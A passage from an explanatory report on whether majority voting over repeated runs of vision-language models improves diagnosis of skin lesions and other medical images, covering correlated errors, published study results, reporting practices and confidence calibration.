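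With endless voting, accuracy equals the share of images on which the model's most likely answer is right. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling. The accuracy of a single run doesn't determine the ceiling. If all 200 images had a *p* of 0.57, one run would again score 57%, but endless voting would score 100%. If half had a *p* of 0.9 and half 0.3, one run would score 60% and endless voting only 50%. To predict the effect of voting, a tester must run each image several times to learn how the model's errors are spread across the images.

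Majority voting discards correct answers that a model gives in only a minority of runs, which matters most when the image shows a cancer. If a model flags a certain melanoma in 30% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of warning the patient. A majority vote over three runs lowers that chance to 22%, and adding more runs lowers it toward zero. A tester who cares mainly about missed cancers could instead count a lesion as suspicious if any of the three runs flags it. This rule would catch the melanoma 66% of the time, but it would also raise more false alarms. A harmless mole that a single run flags 20% of the time would be flagged 49% of the time under this rule, compared with 10% under a majority vote.

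### More than two diagnoses

When there are several possible diagnoses, the right one wins if it gets more votes than each of the wrong ones, even if it gets less than half of the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a version of the jury theorem for this case in 2001. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, a large enough group will almost certainly choose the right answer.

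A model gains more from voting when its errors are spread over many diagnoses than when they are concentrated on one. Suppose a model shown a seborrhoeic keratosis gives the correct diagnosis in 40% of runs, "melanoma" in 30% and "naevus" in 30%. Voting over a very large number of runs would give the correct diagnosis. If the model instead answered "melanoma" in 50% of runs and "naevus" in 10%, voting would give the wrong diagnosis, even though single runs were correct just as often. GPT-6 Astra's errors in basal cell carcinoma seemed to be concentrated on one diagnosis.

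When the correct answer is only slightly more common than the wrong ones, combining a few answers improves accuracy very little. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, a three-answer vote with random tie-breaking is right 42% of the time. Even a 100-answer vote is right only about 80% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy slowly when a wrong answer is the most common. If the correct answer stays at 40% but one wrong answer rises to 50%, a three-answer vote is right 39% of the time. A tester who sees no change with three votes therefore can't conclude that the model's runs all agree.

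Voting can also discard a correct answer that the model sometimes produces. In the 200-image example, 64 runs on one of the hardest images would include at least one right answer 96% of the time, but the right answer would almost never win the vote. Bay and Yearick call the share of questions with at least one right answer *coverage*, and point out that it keeps rising with more runs after the vote's accuracy has stopped improving. A specialist might still benefit from seeing all the diagnoses that came up, since she can check a rare suggestion herself, which a patient who receives only the winning answer can't do.

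### Why more runs don't remove a shared error

The runs don't meet Condorcet's condition of independence, even though each involves its own random draws, because they all start from the same photograph, prompt and trained model. Glare that hides the pigment at the edge of a melanoma will do so in every run, and if the training data contained few melanomas without pigment, that will affect every run too.

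The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes like these make votes correlated even when no voter influences another. A very large group then gets the right answer only when the evidence its members share points to it. *Odds Law* (2026) states as a theorem that, as voters are added without limit, the error rate of a two-way vote approaches the probability that the shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. In the 200-image example this happens on 80 images, which gives the 40% error rate in the last column of the table.

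The encyclopedia contrasts this with a case in which each doctor runs a new test on the patient. Each vote then adds new information instead of another interpretation of the same result, and a large group can do much better. Even so, something about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable. Running a model ten times on one photograph is like asking ten similarly trained doctors to read a single test result.

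Correlation also limits how much repeated runs improve the estimate of a model's accuracy. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey research, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same image, then *k* runs are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand runs are worth only about ten. The correlation is usually higher when some images are easy and others nearly impossible. In the 200-image example it is 0.42, so five runs per image are worth 1.9 independent ones. The 1,000 answers would therefore pin down the model's single-run accuracy about as precisely as one answer each on 370 different images. If new images are available, they are the better use of the money.

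This formula describes the precision of the accuracy estimate, and Bay and Yearick keep it separate from the limit on what voting can achieve. A majority vote over ten runs can change an answer even if ten runs estimate the model's overall accuracy little more precisely than two would.

### What happened on language tasks

The following experiments used written questions, except for one that used video. They show how voting can change accuracy, but we can't use their scores to predict how much it would help on skin images.

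In the original tests of majority voting, Wang and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google language model of the time. A vote over 40 runs raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on school maths problems and from 35.8% to 48.3% on a set of algebra questions. Five or ten runs gave most of the gain. The baseline was a single answer produced by always taking the most probable token, which was sometimes more accurate than a typical random run. On the algebra questions, one smaller model scored 23.6% with this baseline, 19.7% with one random run and 24.9% with a vote of five runs. Voting therefore shows a larger gain when compared with a random run, the only baseline available for models that don't allow a temperature of zero.

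Majority voting works unusually well for maths problems because an arithmetic slip can produce any of thousands of wrong numbers. A skin lesion has only a few plausible wrong diagnoses, so wrong runs are more likely to give the same answer, which can then win the vote.

Results were less encouraging on harder questions with few options. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Compared with a single run, voting over all 64 answers lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The 200-image example follows the same pattern but has a smaller share of hard questions.

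The figures of 56.6% and 65.7% make voting look worse than it was, because Bahuguna counted any fall in accuracy, however small. If the model got a question right in 2% of runs and voting reduced that to zero, the question counted as harmed. Accuracy fell by up to 47 percentage points on some questions and rose by as much as 70 on others. Bahuguna also tried to predict which questions voting would help. One rule was to stop after eight runs if at least six agreed, and otherwise to vote over 64. This used about a third fewer runs than always voting over 64 but was no more accurate.

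### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Leading models now usually reason at length before answering, which changes how their errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this effect on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The trained model stays the same in both modes, so any difference must come from the reasoning. Each model answered every question from five sets of maths, science and general questions eight times in each mode.

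For each question Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random, were the same. If *n* runs are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, this chance is

Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

For example, if six of eight runs on a melanoma give wrong answers, four "naevus" and two "seborrhoeic keratosis", the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%. This rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 59% to 77% on questions with ten options, and from 30% to 49% on one set of maths problems. Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the wrong answers in the two modes came partly from different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both modes often got wrong. The rate was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons with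 enough data.

This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were right, where a vote is likely to go wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average. On the main set of maths problems, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors of a single run whether or not the models reasoned. On the other four sets, it removed 16% of the errors for models that reasoned and 9% for those that didn't. Voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a question that the model got right in most runs, with a rate of at most 0.2%. This is good evidence for voting with capable models on questions they can mostly answer. It is less reassuring for difficult skin lesions, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were right less than half the time.

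Zhang and colleagues studied why runs that get a question wrong often give the same wrong answer. They used some of the runs to estimate how likely each wrong answer was for each question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and measured how much of the agreement in the other runs this reproduced. For models in the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on four-option science questions and 59–78% on open maths questions. For five open models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. So on questions with a short list of options, a model's answers behave mostly like independent draws from fixed probabilities that differ by question, and more runs give a clearer picture of those probabilities without changing them.

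The same problem appeared when a commercial model answered questions about videos. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, below both a separate single run (78.5%) and the best of the three (80.2%). When Gemini misread a scene, for example by counting one person twice across two shots, at least two of the three runs usually contained the same mistake. The gap of about one point between the vote and the separate run could be due to chance. Comparing the vote with the best run is unfair because the best run can be identified only after the answers are marked. The average accuracy of the three runs is a fairer baseline.

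### Weighting the votes by confidence

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more confident runs more weight in the vote, using eight models on the five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after Holm's correction. Even without the correction, only five reached a *p*-value below 0.05, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Wang and colleagues also found little difference in 2022. PaLM scored 74.1% on the school maths problems when its answers were weighted by their probability and 74.4% when they were simply counted.

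Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason. When a run of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, it typically gave its chosen option a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the next one. The model's reasoning settles the choice before it writes the letter of its answer, so the probability of that letter does little to separate good runs from bad ones on the same question. Whether agreement between runs can warn a user about a doubtful answer is a separate question from whether weighting improves the vote.

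### Votes across different models

Different models may make different mistakes, which would bring a vote among them closer to Condorcet's conditions. But the models also need to be similarly accurate for the vote to beat the best one. Suppose three models answer a two-way question independently, and one is right 80% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 74% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. If the two weaker models were each right 75% of the time, the majority would be right 86% of the time. The vote matches the best model when the weaker two are each right two-thirds of the time, and this threshold is higher if the models tend to be wrong together.

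How often different models are wrong together depends on how researchers measure it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random runs. These errors didn't become rarer in larger models, unlike errors that varied between runs. But Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one, which favours voting across models. Zhang and colleagues, however, cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

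These figures are compatible because the 9.6% includes questions that the second model got right, while the 60% leaves out every question that either model got right. The 9.6% also counts an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every run. The 9.6% is more useful for judging whether a second model could correct the first, and the 60% for judging what happens when neither model answers correctly.

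A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the best.

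Ma and Zhang tested a more cautious arrangement on 150 competition maths questions. One model answered each question by majority vote over 16 runs, and a second model could replace that answer only if at least five of its own eight runs agreed on a different one. They also tried thresholds of six, seven and eight. When the second model was stronger, this improved on the first model's results at some thresholds but never beat the second model alone. Pairing the two best models gave no clear gain over the better one. A tester who wants to combine GPT, Claude and Gemini should therefore compare the vote with the best single model, and use a different set of images to choose that model.

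### Altered images and new evidence

A tester can also vary the photograph before each run, for instance by rotating, cropping or resizing it. This might help if an error depends on an incidental detail of processing, such as where the lesion falls on the grid of small squares into which the software divides the image. It is unlikely to help if the lesion looks like another disease.

Results from text tasks give limited support for varying the input. Wang and colleagues arranged the worked examples in their prompt in 40 different orders and took a majority vote over the answers. This raised the accuracy of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, on school maths from 17.1% to 19.2%, whereas a vote over 40 random runs with a fixed prompt reached 27.7%. Bahuguna cites more recent work in which errors by GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed the same when researchers reworded the question.

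Shuffling the list of diagnoses before every run, not just once per case, tends to cancel out a model's bias towards one position in the list. With a fixed order, the majority vote would reinforce that bias. Althoubi describes an audit in which the accuracy of majority votes fell from 50% to 29% when the options changed places, which suggests that the runs had agreed partly because of where the options were listed rather than what they said.

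New evidence is more likely than rereading the old evidence to correct an error that repeated runs share. In Ma and Zhang's maths test, the 16-run vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one run gave the correct answer for 87.7% of questions. So for more than half of the questions the vote got wrong, no run had given the correct answer, and no method of counting could have recovered it. Eight further runs of the same model rarely changed the result. But having the model write eight computer programs to solve the problem, and accepting a new answer when at least six of them produced it, corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. Nobody can compute a diagnosis this way, but a second photograph in better light or a dermoscopic image could supply information missing from every earlier run.

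## What voting did when it was tested on medical images

Few researchers have published single-run and voted scores for the same skin images. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) did so for three VLMs in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, and voting made almost no difference to any model's scores.

### Three runs on 52 lesions

The team took 26 invasive melanomas and 26 naevi from the ISIC Archive, all with dermoscopic images and a pathologist's diagnosis. Many of the naevi were atypical, so this was a hard set. In April 2026 they uploaded each image three times to the ordinary web versions of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, at default settings. The prompt asked for "benign" or "malignant", along with details such as the patient's age and the lesion's size.

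| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one run | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 63.5% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Melanomas the vote caught | 16 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 10 of 26 |
| Naevi the vote cleared | 17 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
| Images whose label changed between runs | 12 (23.1%) | 8 (15.4%) | 13 (25.0%) |
| Images right in all three runs | 26 | 27 | 24 |
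| Images right in two runs | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Images right in one run | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Images right in no run | 14 | 17 | 15 |

The paper does not report the last four rows, but its totals allow only one set of values for them. Voting changed little because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The vote corrected one wrong answer for each image that the model got right in two of the three runs, but overruled one right answer for each image that the model got right in only one. For Claude, that meant seven gains and five losses out of 156 answers, a net improvement of two-thirds of an image per run. Gemini lost two-thirds of an image and GPT-5.4 lost a third. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

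Most of the vote's errors were unanimous. Claude was wrong in every run on 14 of the 19 images its vote got wrong, Gemini on 17 of 22, and GPT-5.4 on 15 of 22. More runs would probably not have changed those votes.

Gemini's result is the most worrying, because its vote missed 22 of 26 melanomas. The published agreement statistics are enough to reconstruct the single runs. Gemini answered "malignant" only 14 times in 156 runs, always for a melanoma. It flagged one melanoma in all three runs, three in two runs, five in one run, and 17 in none. The majority vote therefore missed the five melanomas flagged in only one run. Counting a lesion as suspicious if any run flagged it would have caught nine melanomas instead of four, with no false alarms among the 26 naevi.

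That is still only a third of the melanomas, and success on these 52 images isn't enough reason to adopt the rule. But the result does show that majority voting is the wrong rule for a model that rarely classifies an image as malignant and is usually right when it does. We can't tell from the totals for Claude and GPT-5.4 how the alternative rule would have worked for them.

### Up to twenty votes on ultrasound cases

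Three runs may be too few to show what voting can do. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, ran four models 20 times on each of 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had five possible answers, a short clinical history and typically three or four images, always including ultrasound and sometimes other scans. Three of the models reasoned before answering, and GPT-4o did not. These are the numbers of correct answers:

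| Model | First run | 5 votes | 10 votes | 15 votes | 20 votes | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 70 | 69 | 68 | 68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 0.08 |

The *p*-values come from Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two sets of answers on the same cases. Only Claude's scores differed significantly. Claude's score rose from 49% to 55% at ten votes and did not rise further with another ten.

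Claude's improvement is less certain than its *p*-value suggests, because the baseline is a single run that may have scored low by chance. Judging by how often the runs agreed, one run could easily score two or three cases above or below the model's average, so the average over all 20 runs would have been a fairer baseline. A direct comparison of the first run with the ten-run vote is also borderline. If the vote corrected six cases and introduced no errors, McNemar's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.03, but if it corrected seven and introduced one error, the *p*-value is 0.07.

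Gemini was the most accurate and consistent of the four models, but it got two fewer cases right with voting. Han and colleagues suggest that a model that repeats its answers also repeats its mistakes, so voting corrects little. The two-case drop could equally be due to chance.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *MMedAgent-RL* (2025), a paper about training teams of medical models, included a three-run vote as a baseline on five sets of questions about medical images. The vote raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 60.9% to 62.0%. Accuracy rose on all five sets, by between 0.4 and 1.9 points, so the gain may well be real, but a test of a few hundred images would be unlikely to detect a gain this small.

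### What carries over to skin

As with ultrasound, voting on skin images will probably give most of its benefit within five to ten runs, and some models will probably gain nothing. Wang and colleagues also saw the gains level off on school maths. For several reasons, Claude's six-point gain is a poor guide to how much voting would help with skin images.

The ultrasound quiz had four options, so wrong answers could be split among several of them. When the only choices are benign and malignant, all wrong answers for an image fall on the same label. The ultrasound cases also included several images and a patient history, so answers from different runs could be based on different evidence, while a single close-up of a mole provides less evidence to draw on.

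Synonyms in free-text diagnoses also need to be merged before the votes are counted. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a study of diagnosis from patients' records, generated ten answers per patient, each with five diagnoses, and turned every disease name into a vector. It then went through the names from most to least common, adding each to an existing group if the cosine similarity was at least 0.85. A looser threshold could merge melanoma with naevus, and a stricter one could split "eczema" from "atopic dermatitis". Because the threshold can change the winner, a tester should set it before marking any answers.

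### Combining different models on skin images

Studies of skin images have also combined answers from different models, though not by a plain majority vote. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* (Boostani, Lallas and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 807 images from a university clinic in Budapest. On ordinary photographs, ChatGPT-4o detected 90.6% of melanomas and Gemini 79.6%, and at least one of the two detected 96.2%.

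The team did not report the pair's specificity, but the separate results set limits on it. ChatGPT-4o misclassified 20.6% of naevi as melanoma, and Gemini misclassified 9.4%. A clinic that acted whenever either model classified a spot as melanoma would act on between 20.6% and 30.0% of naevi, depending on how many naevi both models misclassified. If the clinic required both models to agree, it would catch only about 74% of melanomas (90.6 + 79.6 − 96.2). In a practice that sees 1,000 spots, of which 20 are melanomas and the rest naevi, adding Gemini to ChatGPT-4o under the "either" rule would catch about one more melanoma and produce up to 92 more false alarms.

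*Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a later review, cites the 96.2% without this context and describes the two models together as achieving "near-complete case capture". The figure doesn't account for false positives, so a pair of models that called every lesion melanoma would score 100%.

The gains look much larger in *Architecting Clinical Collaboration* (Thakrar, Basavatia and Daftardar, 2025). Seven small open models answered questions about patients' own skin photographs, such as where the rash was and what colour it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read all seven answers, examined the images itself and gave a final answer. It was told not to assume that an answer was correct because the models agreed on it. On the test cases this system scored 70.6%, against 37.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best single model in earlier checks.

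Most of that gap probably has little to do with combining answers. On the validation cases, which the team used during development, the combined system scored 71.2%, only four points above Qwen's 67.2%. On the test cases, Qwen's accuracy on the colour question fell to 1%, far below chance, which suggests a technical fault. Gemini also received the pictures, so it may have supplied some of the right answers on its own. The questions also asked for descriptions rather than diagnoses.

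The system was an entry in a public competition with 100 test cases. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the MEDIQA-MAGIC Task at ImageCLEF 2025* that the two best teams, which scored 76% and 71%, both combined several models. The third team scored 57%. The top two also used large commercial models, which most of the other teams did not, so the ranking doesn't show how much of their lead came from combining models and how much from using better ones.

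### How much the answers change

In the study by Güler and colleagues, each model changed its label for between 15% and 25% of the images at least once in three runs. A patient who asks twice will see a change less often, because when three runs split two to one, only two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two runs on the same image therefore disagreed 15% of the time for Claude, 10% for Gemini and 17% for GPT-5.4.

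The more times a model is run, the more images get a different answer at least once, which makes studies with different numbers of runs hard to compare. If a model calls a lesion benign 80% of the time, three runs will all agree 52% of the time, but ten runs only 11% of the time. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, a study of dental X-rays, ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition for 62.5% of images and Gemini for 37.5%. Those figures mean little without the number of repetitions. The rate at which two runs disagree is easier to compare because it doesn't grow with the number of runs.

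Many papers report Fleiss' κ instead, which corrects the agreement between runs for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the study by Güler and colleagues, Gemini changed its answers least but had the lowest κ, 0.37, against 0.69 for Claude. Pairs of Gemini's runs agreed 90% of the time. But a model that answers "benign" in 91% of runs would agree with itself 84% of the time even if it ignored the images, and (0.90 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) is about 0.37. *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting* has a more extreme case. GPT-4 gave three identical answers for 84.2% of reports, but κ was −0.005 because nearly all the answers were the same word. Testers who report κ should therefore also report the plain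 disagreement rate.

Other dermatology studies have found more consistent answers, but on easier tasks. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis, severity grading*, Boostani, Gisondi and colleagues (2026) ran a subset of their photographs through four models twice. The two diagnoses matched in 100% of cases for ChatGPT-5, 95% for ChatGPT-4o, 92.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper gives the subset size as 30, but the last three percentages are impossible with 30 cases and would fit 40. In *Performance of Vision–Language Models Compared with 252 Medical Students*, which used ten dermatology exams, the newer Gemini 3 Pro varied least of four models and was also the most accurate.

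A model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Gemini did when it called 17 melanomas "benign" three times each. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) therefore count the share of cases that a model gets right in every run. They used Gemini to screen 43 home videos of young children for autism, with the temperature at zero. With the simplest method, a single run was right for 69.0% of the videos on average, but all three runs were right for only 60.5%. The method also flagged nine of the 31 typically developing children in every run, so a majority vote would have flagged them too.

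They also sent an identical request to Gemini 2.5 Pro five times, and the best run scored 7.0 percentage points higher than the worst, a difference of three videos. A tester who tried two prompts once each on a set of this size could easily pick the worse one.

Li and colleagues reduced the variation by having the model list what it saw and leaving the decision to a fixed scoring rule. This raised the share of videos judged correctly every time to 74.4%. They had set the rule's cut-offs on an earlier run over the same videos, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. A similar method might work for skin disease, since dermatologists already have checklists for scoring dermoscopic features.

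### How repeated runs mislead

The most common mistake is to count runs as if they were patients. GPT-5.4's 156 runs covered only 52 lesions. The majority vote was right on 30 of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 44% to 70%, and that includes the 50% a coin toss would score on this set. Counting runs instead gives 91 right answers out of 156 and an interval of 50.5% to 65.8%, which makes the model appear to do better than chance. All three models have intervals entirely above 50% only when runs are counted as cases, although Claude's interval by lesion comes very close, at 49.9% to 75.2%.

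Güler and colleagues state that the 52 lesions are the independent units, and they used 52 for their statistical tests and for the intervals around sensitivity and specificity. They used 156 only for the intervals around overall accuracy, which is the figure readers tend to quote.

The three runs added a little information about the average accuracy of a single run. By the formula for correlated runs that Bay and Yearick use, GPT-5.4's 156 answers are worth about 67 independent ones, and the interval becomes roughly 46% to 69%. Running every image 100 times and counting the answers as 5,200 cases would have shrunk the interval to about 57% to 60% without adding any patients.

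Using several photographs of one patient causes the same problem. The psoriasis study had 303 photographs of 160 patients, and Boostani and colleagues computed their intervals as if the photographs were independent. A model that recognises psoriasis on a patient's left elbow will probably recognise it on the right one too, so the interval for ChatGPT-5 should be wider than the 89.7–95.4% they give.

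Choosing the number of votes after seeing the scores is a subtler error. The ultrasound study's abstract gives Gemini's accuracy as 70 out of 94, which was its score with one run or five votes. With all 20 votes, it scored 68. This two-case difference hardly affects the conclusion that Gemini did best, but it can create or hide most of the effects in the table, where scores changed by +6, −2, +1 and +3 cases from the first run to 20 votes.

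Voting may even help on one set of cases and hurt on another, so results on validation data may not show whether it will help on new cases. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* reports results for voting with small models on speech transcripts. On the validation data, voting lowered LLaMA 3B's score from 0.78 to 0.75 and left LLaMA 8B's unchanged. On the test data, it raised LLaMA 3B's score by 0.005 and LLaMA 8B's by 0.05.

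Some papers count a case as solved if any run was right. Bay and Yearick described this measure as coverage, and *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) calls it pass@k. It suits code, because a programmer can run each attempt and keep the one that works, but nobody can check three diagnoses that way without a biopsy. Under this rule, Claude would have scored 73% on the 52 lesions, GPT-5.4 71% and Gemini 67%, while three coin tosses per lesion would have scored 87.5% on average.

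Pass@k is different from flagging a lesion when any run returns "malignant". A clinic can apply that rule without knowing the diagnosis, whereas pass@k counts a right answer among the runs without providing a way to pick it out.

A final mistake is to compare a voted model with a single doctor, because doctors also do better in groups. Thakrar and colleagues cite a study in which groups of physicians reached 85.6% accuracy and individuals 62.5%. This 23-point gap is far larger than any gain from repeated runs described here, presumably because doctors differ from one another more than a model's runs do. Han and colleagues compare Gemini with a median human accuracy of 59%, which appears to be the median share of the quiz's users who got each case right. If so, at least 59% of users were right on half of the cases, and a vote among users would have given the correct answer on all of those.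 It would probably have been correct on many others too, since 40% of the votes can be enough to lead among five options. A human vote might therefore have scored about as well as Gemini.

Dolphin and Knowles avoided an unequal comparison by comparing one answer from each model with one dermatologist. Comparing a majority vote of ten runs with one doctor can still be useful to a clinic that has one doctor and can afford ten runs, but only for judging cost and convenience. It doesn't show that the model reads skin better than a doctor does.

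### What to report

A study that repeats its questions should give readers enough to undo the vote:

- **The average score of one run, with the lowest and highest.** A patient who asks once gets the single-run accuracy. Güler and colleagues give the average but not the score of each round, so the spread is unknown.
- **The voted score, with sensitivity and specificity before and after voting.** Gemini's overall accuracy fell by about one point with voting. Its sensitivity fell from 18% to 15%, and that matters more.
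- **The number of runs, *k*, and when the testers chose it.** They should also say whether each run had a new conversation. In the psoriasis study, the testers cleared the model's memory only after every five images, so earlier pictures could have influenced later answers.
- **The rules for ties, missing answers and synonyms.** *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy* gives a clear example: two matching answers out of three decided the result, and three different answers counted as "inconclusive". *UVLM* (2026) describes a free tool for testing VLMs that drops unreadable answers before it counts. This is reasonable, but a five-run vote may then rest on two answers. The tool's default is two runs, which can't produce a majority unless they agree.
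- **An interval that treats each patient as one unit.** With one image per patient, the Wilson interval for the voted score does this. With several, the tester can use a bootstrap: draw as many patients as the study has, at random and with repeats allowed, keep all the images and runs of each, and compute the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.
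- **The cost and time per case.** At the $0.0045 per case that Dolphin and Knowles paid for Gemini 3 Flash, ten runs on 200 images cost $9. Reasoning models are slower and use more tokens. In the ultrasound study, one run of Claude took 29 seconds per case and ten took nearly five minutes, though a tester can send the requests at the same time. Over the 94 cases, Claude needed about 140 extra runs for each additional correct answer.

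The voted score would also vary if the testers repeated the whole procedure. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* reports that the accuracy of five-run votes on medical text questions varied by about half a percentage point between repetitions. The variation would be larger with only 52 images. GPT-5.4 changed its label for 13 of them between runs, so a new set of three runs could plausibly change its voted score by two images, or about four percentage points. That is more than voting changed any of the three models' scores.

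## Checking whether a given answer can be trusted

A model that diagnoses about 60% of lesions correctly could still be useful if its wrong answers were flagged, because a doctor could then review only those. Testers can use the model's stated confidence and the agreement between its repeated runs to look for wrong answers, but neither separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a clinic would need. Runs can also agree perfectly on an answer that doesn't depend on the image.

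### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Dolphin and Knowles had each of their three VLMs rate its confidence in every diagnosis from 1 to 5, the scale that SCIN's dermatologists used, on all 318 cases that the whole panel had judged good enough to diagnose. The average rating for the first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. A model would produce similar figures if it rated nine cases in ten a 4 and the rest a 5. Such ratings are little help in deciding which patients to refer to a doctor, because referring those rated below 4 would send hardly anyone and referring those rated below 5 would send nearly everyone.

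The little variation that remained in the models' ratings was almost unrelated to how confident dermatologists were about the same case. The correlation with the dermatologists' average confidence was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at 0.18, the dermatologists' confidence accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the model's ratings. A clinic that relied on these ratings would therefore not catch the cases its own doctors find doubtful. The low correlation doesn't by itself prove that the ratings are useless, because a case that is hard for doctors may not be hard for a model.

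The ratings were also too high. When Gemini rated a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed the same disease 67% of the time. The figure was 47% for GPT-4o-mini, and Claude fell in between. Lower ratings went with lower agreement, but this comparison pooled first, second and third diagnoses. A model usually rates its third guess below its first, and third guesses are less often right, so the pattern could appear even if the ratings carried no information about which patients need a doctor.

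Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into groups *b* of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n*_b in each group:

Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 60 lesions, of which it diagnoses 70% correctly, and 70% on another 40, of which it diagnoses 60% correctly. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the lesions, which is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

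A referral rule needs confidence ratings that help separate right answers from wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gives 60% confidence for every lesion and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which lesions to check. Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if higher ratings still go with more accurate answers. A clinic that knows from a test that "90%" answers are right 70% of the time can read 90% as 70%.

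The VLMs in the melanoma study by Güler and colleagues were overconfident to very different degrees. Average stated confidence was 69 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.7, which was right in 62% of runs; 72 for GPT-5.4, which was right in 58%; and 87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right in 59%. Gemini also missed most of the melanomas, so a patient who compared the three answers and believed the most confident one would have relied on the model most likely to miss a melanoma.

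### Agreement between runs

If a model gives the same diagnosis ten times out of ten, it seems reasonable to trust it more than if the runs split six to four. Han and colleagues tested this on their ultrasound cases with two measures. One was the vote share, the share of the 20 runs that gave the most common answer. The other used entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer *i*, and *k* is the number of possible answers, then

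*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, and the agreement score is 1 − *H* / log₂ *k*

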